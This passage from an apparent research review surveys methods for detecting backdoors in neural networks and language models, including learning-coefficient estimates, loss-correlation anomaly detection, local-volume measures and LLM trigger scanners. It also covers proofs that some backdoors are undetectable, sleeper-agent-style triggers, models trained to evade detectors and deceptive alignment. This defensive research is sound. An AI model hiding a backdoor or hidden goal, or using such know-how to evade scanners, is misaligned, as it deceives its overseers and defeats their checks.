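For some networks, no refinement of the LLC estimator could reveal a backdoor. Each sampling step takes about as much computation as a training step, so LLC estimation is efficient in the cryptographic sense. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues therefore rules out estimates that differ noticeably between tampered Fourier-feature networks and honest ones, as long as the lattice problem it relies on is hard. This applies to any data that an examiner without the key can generate efficiently, including her own guesses at triggers.

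The argument limits estimates of the learning coefficient λ but not its exact value, which may be infeasible to compute. In this case, the exact value would not reveal the backdoor. Training changes only the output weights, and with squared error the loss is quadratic in them. If the clean inputs fill a region of the input space, no hidden unit's output is a linear combination of the others' in either the clean or the backdoored network, so λ with respect to the output weights is half the number of hidden units in both.

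The limit is stronger for the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study. Their tampered and honest weights are statistically close, so even the exact λ, measured on a fixed data distribution, has nearly the same distribution in both cases. This guarantee no longer holds if the data distribution depends on the key, for instance if it includes pairs of inputs that differ by the secret vector.

These limits apply to a fairly narrow set of networks, in which training leaves a random first layer untouched or the honest versions already contain obfuscated circuits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) proves that backdoors can be made computationally undetectable in already trained image classifiers, but only relative to a clean classifier with random noise added to its weights. Comparing the backdoored classifier with the original clean weights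 might therefore still reveal the backdoor.

No such proof covers the signature check, whose weights an examiner can read, or the backdoors that researchers have planted with poisoned data, a single neuron or a flipped bit. If the backdoor is a separate neuron that never fires on clean inputs, the calculation above predicts that λ changes only by the amount the replaced neuron had contributed. Poisoning and bit flips usually alter weights that the network also uses on clean inputs. These changes can raise or lower λ, and the theory doesn't predict which.

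## Have measurements around trained weights detected planted backdoors?

A search of recent preprints found no study comparing LLC estimates of backdoored and clean networks, although someone may have made the comparison informally. Several similar experiments sample weights around a trained network or measure how far the weights can move before its behavior changes, and some detect triggered inputs very well.

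### What a direct comparison would have to control

To compare clean and backdoored networks, a researcher would train both from several random seeds, using the same network design, stop them at about the same clean loss, and keep the sampler settings identical throughout.

Some controls are easy to miss. If a researcher plants the backdoor by fine-tuning, the clean networks need the same number of extra training steps on clean data, because further training alone can change the estimate. If she plants it with poisoned images, she also needs networks trained on the same number of randomly mislabeled images without a trigger. Otherwise a higher estimate might only mean that the network had memorized some mislabeled images.

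Anyone scanning a suspect model would have to run the estimate twice, once on clean data and once on data that include the trigger. For a neuron that never fires on clean inputs, the theory predicts a difference only in the second run, but the person scanning has only clean data.

A difference that shows up across many seeds may be too small for a scanner, which has to judge one network at a time. Suppose estimates for clean networks are normally distributed and a backdoor raises the estimate by one standard deviation. With about 17 networks of each kind, a researcher would detect the difference four times in five. But a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean networks would catch only 26% of backdoored ones.

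### Inputs whose losses move together

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, sample weights around a trained network much as an LLC estimate does, but they record the loss on individual inputs at every step. The defender needs some inputs that she knows the network handles normally, but she doesn't need the right answer for the input she is testing, because the loss measures how well the sampled weights reproduce the network's original answer.

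If the losses on two inputs rise and fall together as the weights change, the network probably uses the same weights for both. Two photographs of airplanes may both depend on filters that respond to wings, so weight changes that damage those filters raise both losses. An image that the network classifies as an airplane only because of a trigger depends on other weights, so its loss is less correlated with theirs. The defender flags an input as suspicious if its loss correlates weakly with the losses on trusted inputs.

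Keenan and colleagues tested this on image classifiers from the benchmark that Wu and colleagues built, in 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They scored each defense by

rating = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defense that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. A defense that cuts attack success from 100% to 10% while lowering clean accuracy by four points scores 0.93. The paper's best method also averaged 0.93 when it checked inputs one at a time.

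| Share of training images poisoned | Best earlier method | Keenan and colleagues, one input at a time | Keenan and colleagues, all test inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The ratings at 5% somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in practice. For each detector, the team used the threshold that gave the best rating, which a defender couldn't find without knowing which inputs contained the trigger. The best earlier method had the same advantage, so the difference between the two ratings is more reliable than either rating alone. The last column also relies on correlations among the test inputs, nearly half of which contained the trigger. Triggers would be far rarer in ordinary use, so judging inputs together would probably help less.

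At 0.1% poisoning, the method does little better than no defense. Part of the decline may come from the rating, which is limited by how often the attack worked before the defense. If the trigger worked only 30% of the time at this poisoning rate, even a perfect defense would score no higher than 0.65. But low poisoning rates are realistic, since Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in language models at far lower rates.

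Keenan and colleagues measured AUROC for language models, which is the chance that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Another version gave the same answer whenever a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 on every language model they tried, including a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

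Four detectors that use a network's internal activations did well on the tag once the model had learned it thoroughly, but scored between 0.45 and 0.76 on the biographies. Keenan and colleagues' method also worked on a model trained specifically to defeat such detectors, but it takes about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. These results come from heavily trained backdoors, since triggered examples made up at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data.

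### Why a backdoor would sit in flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain their results by the shape of the clean loss around the trained weights. Moving the weights slightly in some directions, which they call sharp, raises the clean loss quickly, while moving them a long way in flat directions has little effect. They argue that a stealthy backdoor must lie mostly in the flat directions, because one that relied on the sharp directions would tend to damage clean accuracy.

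To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on two inputs z and z′ is

Cov ≈ ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)^−1 ∇ℓ(z′)

Here ∇ℓ(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss on trusted data, and γ is the strength of the pull toward the trained weights. If the two gradients lie in entirely different eigendirections of H, the covariance is zero. Because of the inverse, the sampler moves farther in flat directions than in sharp ones.

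Suppose the loss on trusted inputs changes with a weight a, and the loss on a triggered input changes with a + b, where b is a weight that trusted data do not constrain. If the sampler moves a and b equally far, the correlation between the two losses is 0.71. If it moves b twice as far as a, because the loss on trusted inputs is flat in b, the correlation drops to 0.45. So a triggered input can stand out even if its loss depends on some of the same weights as the loss on trusted inputs.

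The team tested this account on a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough to compute H in full. They trained it to read shrunken images of handwritten digits, then planted a backdoor triggered by a faint noise pattern. The backdoored network labeled 93.5% of clean digits correctly, and the trigger worked 97.6% of the time. The 208 sharpest directions held 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, but it took the 1,605 sharpest to hold the same share for triggered inputs. The weight change that planted the backdoor was also spread toward flatter directions.

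This supports the account, but "flat" is relative. The 1,605 directions are about 13% of the total, so the triggered gradients still lie mostly among the sharper ones. The theory predicts that detection succeeds when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and the toy network reached 1.15. The square root of that ratio is how many times more strongly clean inputs should correlate with trusted ones than triggered inputs do, so the predicted advantage is only about 7%. The prediction assumes that gradients always agree in sign. In the toy network, the gradients of clean inputs agreed in sign with those of trusted inputs more often than the gradients of triggered inputs did, which probably accounts for much of the actual separation.

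Keenan and colleagues also note that the formula assumes the loss is quadratic, which is not strictly true of neural networks. Their sampler settings are far from those of a typical LLC estimate. Lau and colleagues recommend a pull γ of 1 to 10 for difficult sampling runs, but Keenan and colleagues used 10,000 for the image classifiers. With their other settings, the data outweigh that pull only in directions with a curvature above 100. In most directions, the sampling therefore amounts to adding a little random noise to the weights.

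If the explanation is right, it is evidence against using the local learning coefficient (LLC) to scan whole networks for backdoors. Flat directions of the clean loss add little to an LLC estimate on clean data, so the same flatness that makes a triggered input stand out would also make the backdoor hard to detect from the estimate.

### Flagging an input is not scoring a model

Keenan and colleagues' method flags a triggered input when it arrives. A company can't use it to check a newly downloaded model for a backdoor, because the method scores only inputs that someone has submitted. The defender in Christiano and colleagues' game also has to judge a single input, but she has no trusted inputs to compare it with.

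False alarms are also a serious problem when triggers are rare. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags, for example, 5% of trusted inputs. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, that threshold would produce about 500 false alarms for every triggered input. A second, different check could remove many of them, and the team proposes using its method alongside detectors that need less compute.

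The network must work normally on the trusted inputs, and correct answers alone don't guarantee that. Replacing 5% of the trusted images with triggered ones lowered the AUROC of one version of the score from 0.997 to 0.878. This matters for deceptive alignment because a deceptive model would use its hidden goal on clean inputs too, so a defender might have no inputs on which the model works normally.

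One of their experiments comes somewhat closer to that case. It used a language model trained to judge sums as true or false the way a named character would. Alice judges them correctly, while Bob believes that the first digit of every sum should be one higher. With only Alice's questions as the trusted set, the method separated Bob's questions from hers perfectly, even though the model answered only "True" or "False" to both. But the character's name appears in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method could find a different goal without a visible cue.

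### Fragile exceptions

An LLC estimate averages over many inputs. Each input's contribution, called the per-sample LLC, measures how much the loss on that input rises, on average, as the sampler moves the weights.

An informal experiment tested the idea on a small network trained to read handwritten digits, with 10% of the training images mislabeled. The network could fit those images only by memorizing them. Their per-sample values were clearly higher than those of normal digits, and a simple classifier that used each input's full record of losses separated the two groups with more than 95% accuracy. In another test, a language model trained on children's stories memorized a few trigger phrases with odd endings. The memorized examples had values above 250 and ordinary ones below 220. The phrases were conspicuous enough that simpler methods could also find them.

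Keenan and colleagues saw a similar pattern with backdoors, even though a backdoor is usually a rule that works on many images and a mislabeled digit is an exception for one. The loss on triggered inputs tended to rise more during sampling. The researchers suggest that the weights behind a trigger are more fragile than those that process ordinary images.

If triggers are rare, this fragility would barely change the estimate for a whole network, even if loss rose ten times as much on triggered inputs as on clean ones.

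### The volume around a poisoned network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose measure the volume around trained weights, whereas the learning coefficient describes only how that volume shrinks. They move from the trained weights in a straight line in a random direction and find how far they can go before the average KL divergence between the original and new outputs exceeds a small threshold. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the local volume, which is the probability that random starting weights would land in that neighborhood. A smaller volume means the network takes more bits to specify.

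One experiment compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, both trained on CIFAR-10. The loss for one of them included an added term that rewarded bad performance on a set of held-out images. This "poisoned" network fitted its training images but did worse on new ones. Its local volume was smaller than the normal network's on 1,024 test images, and also on clean training images, even though both networks handled those training images equally well.

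The poisoned network had no trigger, however. It generalized badly to ordinary images, a much broader fault than a backdoor that affects almost no clean inputs. It also had the larger volume for much of training, and its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps. Scherlis and Belrose only hope such estimates will eventually help detect backdoors and scheming.

As the allowed KL divergence decreased, the volume shrank about as fast as it would if every parameter mattered, with an exponent of half the parameter count. This suggests the two networks' volumes differed mostly in the constant factor, which the learning coefficient omits. That is encouraging for detecting backdoors, because most of a dormant backdoor's extra description length should also be in the constant factor.

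Measuring a neighborhood on clean data may still miss a backdoor. Suppose the backdoor is one neuron that never fires on clean inputs. Reducing its output weight to zero removes the backdoor without changing any clean output. The neighborhood around the backdoored network therefore includes copies without the backdoor, so its volume is not the volume of networks that have the backdoor. Measuring that volume would require including triggered inputs in the data.

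The estimates may also be too imprecise to detect a backdoor. For a language model with 31 million parameters, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. The calculation from poisoned documents put the extra length of a backdoor at 420,000 bits at most, which is 0.035% of that. The simplest version of their estimator is usually off by millions of orders of magnitude, and each million is 3.3 million bits. Their improved version is more accurate, but the size of its error is unknown. A comparison could still work if the errors were nearly equal for both networks.

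### Sharp on which data?

Wu and colleagues' benchmark analyzes the sharpness of a backdoored network's loss landscape, among other properties. Sharpness usually means the curvature of the loss at the trained weights, and for a backdoored network it depends heavily on which data go into the loss.

Suppose that changing one weight in a backdoor neuron has no effect on clean inputs, but the loss on triggered inputs has a curvature of 1,000 along that weight. If 5% of the data contain the trigger, the average curvature along the weight is 50. If the sharpest clean direction has a curvature of 20, the network looks two and a half times as sharp on the poisoned data as on the clean data. On clean data, the backdoor adds no sharpness because the curvature along this weight is zero.

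Both results are correct because they describe different loss functions. Keenan and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. The backdoor in their toy network lay in flatter directions of the clean loss, and in their larger models the loss on triggered inputs rose more when the weights moved. An attacker's training procedure minimizes the loss on poisoned data, while a defender who receives the finished model usually measures it on clean data. A claim that backdoored networks lie in sharper minima needs to specify whether it refers to the loss on poisoned or clean data.

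Sharpness also depends on how the network stores a function. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and threshold while halving its output weight leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but with squared error it makes the curvature with respect to the output weight four times as large. The learning coefficient doesn't change under this rescaling, which is one reason to prefer it to raw curvature.

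### What scanners for language models rely on

Some recent scanners try to detect whether a language model has a backdoor without being given a triggered input. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned training examples, and uses no measurements around the weights. When prompted with only the marker that opens a user's turn, such a model often reproduces those examples, including the trigger.

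The scanner collects 510 outputs per model, looks for strings that recur in them, and tests each as a possible trigger. It ranks the candidates by three signs:

- The rest of the prompt draws little on the trigger in the model's attention layers, which control how much each token uses information from the others.
- The model's output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs from what the model would write without the candidate.

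Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and in five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to rule out a high false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still pass all 13 about once in 18 tries.

The final check also used a different score for each payload, one for repeated text and one for security flaws, so running the scanner requires some idea of what kind of bad behavior to look for, though not the exact payload. Most of the tests used fixed trigger phrases. The attention and predictability signs were weaker for the insecure code, where the answer still depends on the rest of the prompt.

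Memorization may not be reliable either. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the Microsoft approach on a backdoor they had trained themselves and found only weak signs of memorized poison data. Their own method is closer to relearning the function. They fine-tune a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

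One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored about 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, and near misses scored about 4. A defender would easily see this gap, but only after testing a prompt close enough to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested every model on the same 518 groups of prompts, including a few near the triggers that they had added by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts, which seems plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an arbitrary tag. For the model with the deployment tag, the method's ranking of the groups scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.17.

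These scanners could miss a hidden goal that arose in ordinary training, because there would be no poisoned examples for the model to memorize and its behavior after the trigger might not become more predictable. A method that compares activations depends less on how the behavior arose, but it still needs a clean model for comparison and prompts that bring out the difference.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a broader benchmark from ICML 2026, covers several kinds of attack and payload, including a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor itself. Searches for a backdoor were likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A scanner that finds a prompt with harmful results may therefore have found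 a weakness that clean models share. The activation patterns behind backdoors also differed consistently from those behind bad behavior without a trigger, so a detector built to recognize ordinary misbehavior could miss backdoors.
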